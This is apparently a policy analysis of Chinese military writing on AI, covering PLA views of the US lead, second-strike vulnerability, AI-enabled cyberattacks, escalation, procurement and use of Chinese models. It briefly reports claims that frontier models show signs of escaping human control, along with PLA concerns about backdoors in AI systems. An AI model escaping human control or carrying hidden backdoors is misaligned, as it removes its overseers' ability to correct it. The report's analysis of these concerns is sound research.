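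PLA authors often write about using AI to speed up the OODA loop and about "multi-agent collaboration", in which many drones or programs divide a task among themselves. The RAND study by Wang and colleagues found "only conceptual discussions" of these two uses, with no concrete applications or published results. By contrast, American forces were using Maven to choose targets in Iran seven months after the period the study covered.

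They found much more evidence of ordinary uses. Army, navy and air force units have all described AI in their warehouses, and there are many reports of AI in education and simulated training. Secrecy could explain part of this difference, because a military has much more reason to hide a targeting system than a smart warehouse. The finding therefore doesn't establish which AI systems the PLA has, only which ones it writes about publicly.

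More recent evidence suggests cooperation between drones has moved past theory. Wang and colleagues themselves mention footage from November 2025 of a GJ-11 drone flying with a crewed J-20 fighter. In January 2026, state television showed work at the National University of Defense Technology in which one operator could control more than 200 drones. The drones could fly in formation and divide up reconnaissance tasks. No enemy was jamming the links in these demonstrations, but the algorithms were running on real aircraft.

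*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, covering AI for command, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, among other uses. A request shows that the PLA wants a capability enough to pay for it, and suggests that the PLA doesn't yet have enough of it or doesn't have it at all.

The gap probably varies by use. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the United States as ahead overall, but quotes a Taiwan-based analyst who thinks China may have passed the United States in AI for drone swarms. China is likely to lead in swarms because it makes cheap drones in enormous numbers, but it is likely to trail in large-scale wartime targeting.

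### The confident texts

Some PLA authors write as if the United States will soon be the one behind. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology's College of Military Education, published an article in August 2025 on a website for party members. She hopes the PLA will pull ahead of the Americans through intelligentization, which, according to Wang and colleagues, she describes as a way of "creat[ing] a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries". In 2017, PLA researchers had used the term "generational gap" for their fear that the Americans would leave them behind.

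Fu is describing an aim, and nothing quoted from her article suggests that the PLA has already opened such a gap. The article is about the party's contributions to building a world-class military, a subject that gives her little reason to express doubts.

Many of the Chinese authors Bresnick studied listed the PLA's problems but still hoped that AI would let China overtake the United States "on the curve". But intelligentization is supposed to build on modern weapons and good networks, so a military that lags in those starts at a disadvantage.

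A PLA Daily article from April 2025 is both optimistic and cautious about humanoid robots. Tang Xueqin and two colleagues, from a university that trains logistics officers, imagine the robots carrying supplies to dangerous places and repairing equipment at the front, and suggest giving them 3D printers to make spare parts on the battlefield. Wang and colleagues see China's humanoid robot industry as a major source of the PLA's confidence. But Tang and her colleagues also write that the robots' power supply and movement control aren't ready, and that their algorithms aren't reliable enough.

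State media coverage of the September 2025 military parade had a similar mixture of ambition and padding. It described the forces on show as highly intelligentized, but of the three examples People's Daily gave, only the unmanned combat systems would help in fighting. The other two were simulations used to rehearse the parade and AI for registering and monitoring the equipment.

### Did DeepSeek change the estimate?

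Neither Bresnick nor Wang and colleagues report any author who puts a number of years on the American lead in military AI. The closest is Fan Gaoyue's 2017 estimate that China was 20 to 30 years behind in semiconductors and system software, which covers only components. Other authors use looser terms, such as "infancy", "half a beat" or a "generation", which has no fixed length. Xi wants the PLA to complete its modernisation by 2035 and to be world-class by mid-century, but these targets are for the whole force, so they can't substitute for an estimate of the gap in AI.

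Chinese analysts are probably right not to give a number for the gap. They can't see inside classified American programmes, or most Chinese ones, and a country can be ahead in swarms and behind in targeting at the same time. Bresnick wrote for CEPA that it is impossible to know which country leads, and in which applications.

In February 2025, the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that runs on AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. CTech's *China’s next-generation weapons* reports that party officials promoted it as an early sign of how China would use AI to catch up with the United States. This was a change of tone, but only in press statements about one vehicle.

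A change is harder to find among the people who write about the PLA's problems. Wang and colleagues' RAND study covers the months before and after DeepSeek's release but doesn't compare the two periods. Some of the worries it cites clearly came after the release, including one in a March 2025 PLA Daily article about AI "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce with apparent confidence. Lim counted more PLA Daily articles about data after DeepSeek's release, and in the first half of 2026 they appeared at almost twice the 2025 rate. The paper's writers certainly hadn't stopped raising the problem, but they may not have been more worried, since PLA Daily was also publishing more about AI in general.

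A better Chinese language model narrows the gap in algorithms and might help officers plan or read reports. It doesn't solve the problems Chinese analysts complained about, because it can't supply records of battles the PLA never fought, keep a drone's data link open under jamming, or teach a commander to cope with the unexpected.

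## Do they fear that AI could give the United States a decisive edge?

A country can trail in military AI without being in much danger. A rival's lead becomes decisive only if it is large enough to settle a war or a crisis, or to make the trailing country's nuclear deterrent unreliable.

AI could give the United States a decisive edge in several ways. American forces could decide and strike too fast for the PLA to respond. They could find the missiles and submarines that China needs to retaliate after a nuclear attack, or break into China's command networks. An American company could also build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, which would help with all of these. PLA authors have written a great deal about speed, much less about nuclear forces and cyberattacks, and almost nothing in public about superhuman AI.

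### What Chinese experts feared from 2016 to 2020

The best baseline is *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a 2020 CSET study of 58 journal articles that PLA officers, defence-industry engineers and academics at leading Chinese universities wrote between 2016 and 2020. CSET applied one framework to all the articles to compare their arguments about military capabilities and strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power has a reason to strike first. It chose working engineers and officers because leaders' speeches and official plans are a poor guide to what a military is developing.

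These writers expected AI to make it easier to find, target and strike enemy forces, mainly through smart munitions, drones and surveillance software. They also expected it to undermine strategic stability, both in general and between China and the United States. Their most common reasons were that AI could raise the risk of miscalculation or escalation and reduce a country's ability to retaliate.

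They were particularly concerned that American AI could overwhelm China's air defences, expose its command systems to attack, or leave it too little time to respond to an imminent strike. The products they had in mind included the AGM-158C, an American anti-ship missile that uses its own sensors to pick out a ship; software that automatically finds and exploits flaws in computer networks; and software for training and decision support.

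CSET found that the writers tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. It compares the error to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The writers also often used the American lead to justify more Chinese research, which gave them a reason to exaggerate it. Their articles are therefore decent evidence of what worried them but poor evidence of what the Americans could do at the time. Some of the exaggerated claims have since become more accurate. For example, a claim in 2018 that the United States had AI that helped choose targets throughout an air campaign would have been wrong, but it would roughly describe the campaign against Iran in 2026.

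### Faster decisions in a conventional war

In January 2025, Gao Kai and Chen Liang, of an air defence brigade in the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, described in PLA Daily how AI could speed up targeting. Wang and colleagues quote their proposal, which resembles how a delivery app assigns orders to drivers. The system publishes a list of targets in real time, estimates how each available weapon would perform and what damage it would do, assigns the strikes without a planner matching weapons to targets in advance, and connects the units that will carry them out.

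The rest of the argument applies Boyd's OODA loop to targeting. The faster side hits the other's radars and command posts first, which slows the other's next decision and gives the faster side time to hit more of them. The slower side may then lose even if it has as many ships and aircraft.

This idea has by far the most support in PLA writing, but most of that support is indirect. Between January 2024 and July 2025, PLA Daily published one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen kill chains. Most of the writers Wang and colleagues quote want this speed for China. Major General Zeng Haiqing, of the Henan Provincial Military District, wrote that intelligent combat systems could achieve "instant kills". An officer who thinks such speed would win a war for the PLA presumably thinks it could win one for the Americans too, but that is an inference. The CSET sample is more direct evidence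 because it consists of writing specifically about American systems and Chinese air defences.

Some PLA authors doubt that faster software would be decisive. Military analysts Zeng and Li wrote in 2024 that AI might "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it, because an enemy could feed the system fake signals, maps and videos. Yuan, Ye and Qin's point that added speed brings diminishing returns is another reason for doubt.

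### Zhang Xicheng's first-mover argument

Zhang Xicheng argues in a PLA Daily essay of 25 November 2026 that latecomers will find it very hard to catch up. This is important because an advantage in speed matters less if the other side can copy it within a few years.

Zhang claims that now and then some force suddenly pushes war into a new form, and that today this force is intelligentization. In Zhang's view, whoever first gains a foothold in unmanned combat, intelligent sensing and quantum information can "define the future" and collect the benefits. Doing nothing would mean handing the initiative on the battlefield to someone else.

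Zhang asserts that a lead will last but doesn't really explain why. It might last because the leader gathers useful data from operations sooner, trains better systems on it, and then gathers still more. But military technology also spreads, as the two air force college teachers pointed out about the Third Offset Strategy in 2014. Zhang's own complaints about the PLA weaken the argument further. Connected data, trained people and realistic exercises all take years, so the first military to get a technology may not be the first to use it well.

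PLA Daily had printed a more sceptical view eight weeks earlier. "Military rules before algorithms" begins from the premise that a technological advantage doesn't automatically become fighting strength. According to the essay, muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through changes in things like organisation, tactics and command, not through technology alone. Nuclear weapons are an odd example, since the bombs of 1945 changed war before anyone had a doctrine for them. Tanks are a much better one, because France had about as many as Germany in 1940 and still lost in six weeks.

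Both essays are meant to get officers to change how they work, and fear of falling behind is useful for persuading them. Zhang writes only of "opponents", so his essay is at most indirect evidence of his view of the United States. It is evidence that PLA Daily's editors are willing to print an argument for moving first, but it can't establish that the high command believes the race is nearly lost.

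### A lower threshold for intervention

Shi Haiming and two colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology worry that autonomous weapons would make the United States more willing to use force abroad. In a 2024 article quoted by Wang and colleagues, they give the example of "an individual hegemonic country", which in this literature almost certainly means the United States. Once it has deployed such weapons widely, they argue, less will deter it from intervening in other regions, and this would threaten those regions' security. Wang and colleagues also read the article as a warning about an arms race.

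The missing step is presumably that AI would reduce American casualties. Shi and his colleagues expect unmanned systems to become as numerous as crewed ones and eventually to be the "main actors" in war. A government that sends machines risks fewer of its soldiers' lives, and so less public anger at home. If that is the reasoning, AI could give Washington an edge by making it more willing to fight, even if its forces were no better at beating the PLA. This matters for Taiwan because the PLA's plans depend heavily on whether the United States would intervene.

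The argument probably holds better for conflicts with weak countries than for one with China. Even with drones, a war over Taiwan would put American ships and bases within range of Chinese missiles, and it could become nuclear. By the same logic, drones might also make China more willing to use force.

Huang Zhong (2020), a civilian scholar who lectures at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *智能武器* ("Intelligent weapons"). Huang argues that states leading in AI will be more willing to use or threaten strategic nuclear weapons to gain an overall advantage, but that a state facing defeat in an intelligentized war might turn to tactical nuclear weapons to regain the initiative locally. By that reasoning, an American edge large enough to win a conventional war could prolong the war by driving the losing side to use tactical nuclear weapons.

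### Finding missiles and submarines

China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Its deterrent therefore depends on a second-strike capability, meaning enough weapons that would survive an attack to hit back. Jingdong Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, reports a Chinese fear that American AI could undermine this capability. It would work roughly like this:

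1. Satellites, drones and other sensors collect more data than people can search.
2. AI picks out China's missile launchers and submarines and follows them as they move.
3. Long-range precision weapons, nuclear or conventional, destroy most of them before they can fire.
4. American missile defences, helped by earlier and more accurate warning, shoot down the few missiles that China launches in reply.

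The United States wouldn't have to carry out the attack to benefit. If both governments believed it would succeed, Washington could take greater risks in a crisis and Beijing would have more reason to back down.

A few military authors have described parts of this sequence. A survey by Alex Lewis Richter for the Jamestown Foundation (2025) cites a July 2021 PLA Daily opinion article, which warned that drone swarms could get through layered air defences and strike first at China's means of nuclear retaliation. The article called this "unilaterally assured destruction", a play on the mutually assured destruction that is supposed to keep nuclear powers at peace. In 2020 three authors in *Cruise Missiles*, a Chinese technical journal, discussed AI's impact on nuclear weapons, and Yuan cites them on the danger to second-strike forces. The basic worry is older than military AI. Zhang Yan, of the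 PLA's National Defense University, wrote in 2018 that conventional precision weapons could threaten an opponent's nuclear forces.

Submarines are a special concern because China has few of them. Richter counts six in service that carry ballistic missiles, compared with 14 American ones. Underwater drones could wait at the narrow passages that a submarine has to use, detect it and follow it. A scholar at the University of International Relations in Beijing wrote in 2024 that Chinese researchers study this problem because China has fewer submarines than other nuclear powers and they perform worse. China may be able to do the same to the Americans. Yuan quotes a study reporting that Beijing has already placed sensors in the oceans and in space, and hopes eventually to track American submarines around the world.

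CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) found a broader loss of confidence in Chinese texts from 2017 to 2022. The texts suggest that, because of new military technology, China can no longer be sure of deterring an attack with nuclear or newer weapons. This finding covers much more than AI, so it is evidence only of a general fear about new military technology.

The evidence for the AI version of this fear is thinner than the number of foreign studies suggests. Yuan and Richter both appear to rely on one article for the American threat to China's second strike, *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, by the civilian scholars Ding and Jiang (2025). (Jiang is the Fudan scholar who agreed with Anthropic's limits on military use.) Yuan's footnote for the claim that American military AI would undermine crisis stability contains only a placeholder,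 "Chinese sources here". The remaining evidence comes from a handful of military and technical authors, and the ones named above all wrote between 2018 and 2021.

Other civilians reject the argument. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The impact of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance"), expect AI to strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrents without upsetting the stability that nuclear deterrents provide. They describe AI as a tool that processes data according to clear rules. Richter's survey lists several practical objections, apparently from the same article. Drones with conventional warheads can't easily destroy hardened silos, and they have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. Launchers can hide in mountain caves, and nobody could deploy enough underwater drones to search the oceans.

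Jia and Wang's description of AI is outdated, but the physical objections hold up better, since smarter software doesn't let a drone carry a heavier warhead. Physical limits protect silos and submarines more than truck-mounted launchers, which an attacker might find mainly by sorting satellite images faster. Even then, the attacker would have to find nearly all the launchers, because a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities. But Beijing can't test how well the American system works. In 2020, CSET considered the danger serious enough to advise American military leaders to weigh the drawbacks before building a system that tracks China's mobile launchers autonomously.

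### Cyberattacks on command systems

In an AI-enabled cyberattack, AI agents search large amounts of data about a network until they find a flaw its owner doesn't know about. They then exploit the flaw with malicious software that rewrites its own code to avoid detection. If the software reached the systems that carry orders or warn of incoming missiles, the PLA could lose control of some of its forces just as a war began.

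According to Jamestown, analysts at the National University of Defense Technology went further in 2021, writing that such attacks could "paralyse" nuclear weapons systems very quickly. The victim would have little time to detect the attack, issue a warning and identify the attacker, so it might feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them. An American cyber advantage could therefore provoke a nuclear attack instead of preventing one. The pressure would be worse for a country that planned to launch on warning, before enemy warheads landed, and the Pentagon thinks China is building early-warning sensors that would give it this option.

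Both of the large foreign studies found military concern about cyberattacks. Such attacks were among the main fears in CSET's sample. In the later articles that Wang and colleagues read, two professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University worry about attacks on the computing centres and power plants that AI depends on, and other authors worry about hidden backdoors. Scholars at the PLA's army research institute have developed a framework for assessing how vulnerable its AI systems are. The claim about paralysing nuclear forces has much less support, which comes mainly from the 2021 article.

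That article came out more than a year before ChatGPT, when an AI that could find serious flaws by itself was mostly a prediction. Anthropic's Mythos can now do this, but disabling a nuclear force takes much more than finding a flaw, because its command networks are usually cut off from the internet. AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws, and some Chinese authors expect a continuous race between attackers and defenders. A better model helps with both attack and defence, so a lead held by American AI companies would matter more directly here than in a naval battle, where ships, missiles and sensors limit what software can do.

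### General and superhuman AI

In American debates, the argument about superhuman AI usually starts with AI research. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it can help design its successor, which can then do the same work more quickly. A lead of a few months grows because the leader improves faster than its rivals. The leader then applies its AI to weapons design, hacking, intelligence and military planning at once. By the time a rival builds an equally good model, the balance of power may already have changed.

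It is hard to find any PLA text from 2025 or 2026 that makes this argument or discusses superintelligence at length. PLA authors who write about intelligentization mostly mean drones, sensors, data and decision support. Zhang Xicheng's warning to latecomers resembles the argument, but the technologies he lists are already familiar to military planners. Specialised or internal journals may contain more, but on the public evidence, no PLA author clearly argues that AI could give a decisive edge in this way.

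Civilian and party outlets have covered the subject more. In January 2026 People's Daily published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who heads an AI safety institute. In November an essay in Qiushi, a party journal rather than a military one, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human control.

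The gap is surprising because some of the Pentagon's suppliers openly aim to build general AI. PLA analysts have studied Maven closely and could have asked what it would become with a much more capable model. Perhaps they consider the question speculative or a matter for civilian scientists.

### Do PLA authors worry about escalation?

Many Chinese authors worry less about an American victory than about a war that neither side can control. Two American studies seem to disagree about how common this worry is in the PLA.

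*Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick 2024) reviews more than 50 Chinese articles, most of them written by people in the PLA or the defence industry. Almost every article that discussed AI and escalation argued that AI would make escalation harder to control. They warned that machines might act faster than commanders could intervene, that complex systems might behave in ways nobody could explain or predict, and that a country in a hurry might deploy such systems before testing them properly. Some also warned that fighting in cyberspace could spread, or that a conventional clash could turn nuclear.

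Authors at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that large-scale military use of AI would make crises more uncertain and harder to control. Scholars affiliated with the PLA Air Force agreed. Others thought autonomous systems could push the two sides towards "infinite escalation".

Bresnick points out that this contradicts much of China's established theory of crisis management. Chinese strategists have generally believed China can control a conventional crisis and even benefit from it, and official PLA guidance from 2013 describes measured escalation as potentially useful. If AI makes escalation uncontrollable, Beijing loses some of that leverage. But the articles aren't authoritative guidance, and Bresnick saw no sign in 2024 that Beijing would soon change its approach.

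By contrast, Wang and colleagues found in their 2026 study that PLA publications largely neglect escalation, along with the spread of weapons of mass destruction, AI acting outside human control, and political instability. They also found no PLA articles specifically about making AI "politically reliable", although civilian authorities have issued several rules on what AI may generate. They suggest that the PLA may take political reliability for granted.

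The two studies disagree mostly because they cover different articles. Bresnick's essay appeared in September 2024, but CSET explains that it draws on his report about obstacles to military AI, which covers 59 articles from 2020 to 2022. Wang and colleagues read articles published from January 2024 onward. Bresnick's search terms also included "deterrence" and "strategic stability", so he was likely to find authors who worry about crises. His "almost every" refers only to the papers that discussed escalation.

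Wang and colleagues found little about escalation, but they were mainly asking how the PLA uses AI in kill chains and logistics. Their 16 journals are nearly all technical, with titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Pattern Recognition and Artificial Intelligence*, and don't include *China Military Science*. An engineer writing about radar signal recognition has no particular reason to discuss nuclear crises. The choice of journals can't fully explain the finding, because Wang and colleagues also searched *PLA Daily* and state television. They did find some discussion of escalation, and they quote Shi's warnings about intervention and instability.

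They say they can't tell why PLA researchers neglect these subjects. The researchers may not be interested or may not appreciate the risks. They may discuss the subjects only in classified or internal journals. The PLA may also leave the subjects to civilian specialists, some of whom do write about them.

At least one military author has since raised two of the neglected subjects. Xie Siqiang (2026), of the Academy of Military Sciences, wrote in PLA Daily in September that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgements and that out-of-control autonomous systems could escalate a conflict. The article, *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* ("Steering AI towards good and building a shared security barrier"), previewed the Xiangshan Forum, the defence conference where China presents its security policies to foreign officials. Xie therefore had a diplomatic reason to mention these dangers, and did not analyse them.

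PLA interest in escalation may have declined after 2022, but the two studies don't show that it did, because a change of journals and questions would produce much the same result. Nobody has run the same search on the same journals for both periods.

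## How do they want China to speed up its own military AI?

PLA authors who want faster progress mostly recommend the same things: more data, software that plans strikes, harder training against simulated enemies, officers who understand AI, and quicker use of civilian technology. They are much less clear about how many decisions a machine should make.

### Xi's instructions

In March 2025 Xi Jinping called for "new-quality combat power", his phrase for military strength drawn from emerging technology. He gave more detail at a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Varma (2026), *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, Xi told the PLA to use more unmanned and intelligent technology, develop its information networks further and "gradually build an intelligent military system". He said the armed forces had made significant progress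 and now needed "decisive" advances.

No Chinese text on military AI has more authority than this one. But the instruction contains no dates or budget and doesn't mention any particular system. "Gradually" also implies a much slower pace than Pete Hegseth's demand that American forces get new commercial models within 30 days. The order is so broad that almost any PLA author can claim to be carrying it out, so an article that cites Xi is weak evidence that he wants what its author recommends.

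Xi was firmer about how to judge the results, calling combat capability the final test of modernisation and asking for rigorous evaluation under realistic conditions. Chinese engineers had complained for years about poor testing, and many of the experts whose articles Bresnick read worried about using AI that wasn't trustworthy enough.

### Two articles in China Military Science

The next issue of China Military Science, in August, carried two articles on AI and command. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian of the Army Engineering University wrote the more ambitious one, and scholars from that university and the National University of Defense Technology wrote the other. Bloomberg reported on both articles, and InternetUA summarised Bloomberg's report.

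Zhu wants software to analyse the combat data the PLA gathers and display the battle as it happens. Algorithms would work out the best plans, and AI would then automate decisions in real time. Zhu also expects "cognitive warfare", the attempt to influence how an enemy thinks and decides, to matter more than fighting in the physical world. According to InternetUA's fuller summary, he urges the PLA to work with machines so that it can outpace an opponent in awareness, command and psychological warfare.

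The second group of scholars gives machines a smaller role. They want the PLA to strengthen decisions that people and machines make jointly, with algorithms helping commanders process information and draw up their own plans. This is closer to the view of writers in PLA Daily, who insist that the commander decides. Lim cites a 2025 article in the newspaper which argued that AI can't settle who holds authority, since only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. By Lim's count, the newspaper's articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, but the number defending the commander's final say grew even faster.

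Zhu may not really disagree, because "automating decisions" could mean letting software choose which sensor to point at an incoming missile, which modern air defences need anyway, or letting it choose what to attack. As a general who runs an engineering university, Zhu also has reason to stress what the technology can do. The two articles show that PLA scholars can propose different amounts of automation in the same issue of the leading military journal, but not which amount the high command prefers.

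Zhu also thinks self-reliance in new technology can become an advantage if China concentrates on a few areas, such as hypersonic weapons, anti-ship ballistic missiles and unmanned systems. He expects fairly small investments there to bring large strategic gains.

### Assigning targets like delivery orders

The clearest proposal for using AI in command comes from Gao Kai and Chen Liang, the air defence officers who compared targeting with a delivery app in PLA Daily in January 2025. In their "order-dispatch" model, each target is an order, each available weapon is a driver, and software matches them.

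A small example with invented numbers shows why this is harder than it sounds. Suppose a force has two weapons and two targets, and the software estimates these chances of destroying each target:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Weapon 2 | 70% | 20% |

A hurried planner might pick the best single match and send weapon 1 against target A, leaving weapon 2 for target B, where it will probably fail. On average, this plan destroys 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 targets. Sending weapon 1 against B and weapon 2 against A destroys 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, even though weapon 1 is less likely to destroy B than A.

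Ten weapons can be paired with ten targets in more than 3.6 million ways, and the possible pairings change whenever a target moves or a launcher runs out of missiles. Software can find the best pairing almost at once and recalculate after each change.

The software in this example can't determine how much each target matters, so the commander has to decide. If destroying A is worth more than three times as much as destroying B, the first plan becomes the better one. The estimates also have to be right. If old data exaggerates weapon 2's chances against A, and the true figure is below 30 per cent, the software will recommend the worse plan without any warning.

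Chinese engineers have worked on versions of this idea. *Model Design of Weapon Target Assignment System Based on Multi-Mode Fusion*, a paper on air and missile defence, borrows three arrangements from commercial services. In "dispatch" mode, a centre assigns each order. In "grab" mode, units claim orders themselves, as drivers do on some ride-hailing apps. The third arrangement combines the two. The researchers checked their design with Petri nets, which diagram a system's possible states and the events that move it between them, and then simulated battles. Each mode had its strengths, but the combination beat a single traditional method on matching time, success rate and overall usefulness. They drew up the design using the US Department of Defense's architecture framework, a standard way of describing how military systems fit together.

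*Order assignment mechanism based on hierarchical decomposition and element matching* (2025), by Zhang Xinyue and three colleagues, addresses another problem, that two operations may need the same unit. Its authors' institutions include the PLA's Naval Aviation University, a naval unit at Sanya and the National University of Defense Technology. Their method maps how operations depend on each other before it assigns tasks. They say this avoids conflicts over resources and leaves commanders with alternatives when the situation changes.

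Both papers present designs that exist only on paper or in simulation, but the PLA has tried something very like the order-dispatch idea with real equipment. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) describes how Norinco's Intelligent Precision Strike System sent out drones during a PLA exercise, used their live data to model the battlefield and track targets, drew up strike plans, passed firing information to weapons and carried out follow-up strikes. However, data links are far easier to maintain in an exercise than they would be in a war with the United States.

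### Data on order

PLA Daily used the same commercial language in July 2026, when it began a series on how data adds to combat strength. The editors wrote that, in a sense, future war would be fought with data. The opening report, by PLA Daily's Sun Xingwei, followed a data team in the Information Support Force, which looks after the PLA's networks. An engineer on the team took more than ten calls in a morning from units placing "data orders".

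Ten years earlier, the team updated paper maps and rarely got a call. Now an air force staff officer wants a map that marks the weakest part of a building, army aviators ask how tall the trees in a forest are, and a duty office wants troop positions, weather and flood warnings on one screen. In one exercise, analysts noticed that a patch of "lawn" kept changing shape over several hours. They concluded that people were responsible, and the commander sent troops who destroyed the mock enemy hiding there.

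The report is more open about past problems than current ones. An engineer recalls a joint exercise in which the network failed, so the team had to wait for a drone to land and then remove its memory card. By the time the data reached the command post, the chance to attack had gone. The engineers say drones can now send such data back in flight. That would resolve one of the PLA's familiar complaints about data and networks, at least for this unit. But PLA Daily launched the series to publicise good practice, and Sun doesn't say how many units get the same service. Much of what he describes is also informatization, which an army needs before it can adopt AI because targeting software relies on data sent over a working network.

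### Training against a machine

PLA Daily presents a Rocket Force brigade's training as a model for other units. In October 2026 the newspaper's Zhang Kejin and two colleagues visited the brigade's digital training centre, where screens showed an unidentified aircraft heading for the brigade's position at 1,000 metres. The commander ordered an alert. At a distant site, crews moved real equipment while the system copied their movements into the simulation. The crews tried to jam the aircraft, but the exercise directors ruled that it could resist jamming. The crews then had to aim a weapon at it while software corrected for wind, humidity and the target's motion.

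Soldiers had complained that an earlier version of the system felt like a video game. The brigade used AI to upgrade it, adding an intelligent "blue force" that can fire digital munitions and try to outwit the soldiers. Software also scores each team and shows who reacted slowly and where cooperation broke down. Instructors used to give these marks partly by impression. Exercises cost less because the brigade moves fewer troops and closes off less land.

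Fighting the same battle repeatedly and changing tactics each time could help make up for the PLA's lack of combat experience. But if the blue force's designers misunderstand American drones, the brigade will learn to beat drones that behave differently from the real ones. Honest scoring may be more valuable than the repeated practice, provided commanders don't alter the results before reporting them to their superiors.

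PLA Daily also urges individual officers to learn AI. In a comment printed with the report, Zhang Kejin tells soldiers they must master this new tool and compares the change to the earlier shifts from swords to firearms and from horses to engines. A September article in PLA Daily calls for "AI thinking" in training and starts with a fighter pilot who receives graphs of the flight and an assessment of the tactics immediately after a virtual air battle. Both pieces make a good case for training with AI but offer much less on how officers should learn when to distrust it, a skill commanders need if the target list is wrong.

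### What does the PLA buy?

The PLA's contracts and requests for bids can help show whether it is following this advice, because it has to spend money on what it orders. CSET researchers have studied both kinds of document from 2023 and 2024.

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, the study that the Fudan analyst Zhang Aoran cited, examined 2,857 PLA contract awards. Established defence companies led, but newer suppliers mattered too. The PLA is therefore using civilian industry, as PLA writers want, but has not handed the work over to it. Cole McFaul, one of the study's researchers, told the Wall Street Journal that the range and "sheer ambition" of the projects surprised him.

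McFaul also worked with Emelia Probasco and Sam Bresnick on the study of requests for proposals, which CSET published in February 2026. In *China's AI Arsenal*, published in Foreign Affairs in March 2026, the three researchers describe requests for software that can steer unmanned vehicles, respond to cyberattacks, follow ships, and find and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. The PLA also wants systems that turn large amounts of data into advice for commanders, as well as drone swarms, which many PLA authors see as an answer to expensive American ships and aircraft.

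These purchases match the published advice quite well. Zhu stresses cognitive warfare, and in several of the documents the PLA asks for tools to make fake images, video and audio. In others it asks for systems to follow international news, identify the political views of foreign populations and predict unrest. The PLA was asking for both before Zhu's article appeared, so Zhu was partly describing an existing programme. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier study of Chinese military purchases, listed information warfare among the PLA's main interests in AI, together with intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance and autonomous vehicles.

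The documents also show a faster approach than Xi's word "gradually" suggests. Many set short deadlines, which lets the PLA run a lot of fairly cheap experiments with the technology it can get now. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul believe that China expects small improvements to add up and isn't waiting for a breakthrough. Beijing also offers subsidies and tax incentives to technology companies that adapt their products for military use.

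They conclude that the PLA "is delivering" and that its experiments will keep the gap with the United States narrow. They have much more evidence about what the PLA asked for and which companies it picked than about what reached the troops and worked. They admit that building a drone is much easier than using it well in battle. They also want Washington to buy faster, so a picture of rapid Chinese progress suits their argument.

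The PLA can buy decision-support software, but not the judgement its officers need when using it. PLA Daily's promise that a commander will remain in charge depends on having commanders who are able and willing to overrule the software.

### Chinese models and American answers

PLA researchers don't need to build a large language model from scratch, since Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release models that anyone can download. In an October 2025 report carried by the Taipei Times, Reuters described how military institutions were using DeepSeek. Reuters said Beihang University had filed a patent for using it to help drone swarms decide how to deal with "low, slow, small" threats, meaning drones and light aircraft. Two dozen of the tenders and patents that Reuters saw concerned drones that could recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. Another group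 of researchers claimed that their system could do planning work that would take a normal team 48 hours, but Reuters couldn't verify this.

Two US House committees gave more examples in November 2026, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). They cited procurement records in which the PLA sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. The PLA has used such models in cyber training for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". It has also explored running DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated networks to write software and act as agents. Some uses are ordinary, such as writing medical records.

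The committees also report that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, another leading AI company, several times, most recently in August. Outsiders don't know what they discussed. The committees' chairmen have a reason to present these contacts as alarming, because they want to keep Chinese models out of American government work, but the procurement records are stronger evidence than the visits.

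American models have also contributed to China's military AI, which fits awkwardly with Zhu's praise of self-reliance. Baptista found, based on a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, that military researchers used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The researchers used distillation, which means they trained Chinese models on the American models' answers. A team can then run its own model on a closed network, beyond the American company's control. Distillation is cheaper than hiring experts to write the answers, but the Chinese model may also learn the American model's mistakes, and the team needs access again to learn from a newer version.

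*Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (2026) describes a language model that Qiu Xinyuan, Chen Honghua and three colleagues designed for command and control. A "data middle platform" is a shared layer that gathers data from separate systems so that different programs can use it. In one example, a user asks what steps a commander goes through to reach a decision, and the model replies that the commander should analyse the enemy, judge the situation and draw up a plan. Any cadet would know this, so the example doesn't show that the model could do a commander's job. The journal received the paper in November 2024 and put it online 16 months later, so the researchers may have moved well beyond it. Such delays in Chinese journals can make the PLA look slower than it is.

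### Does an American design suit a centralised army?

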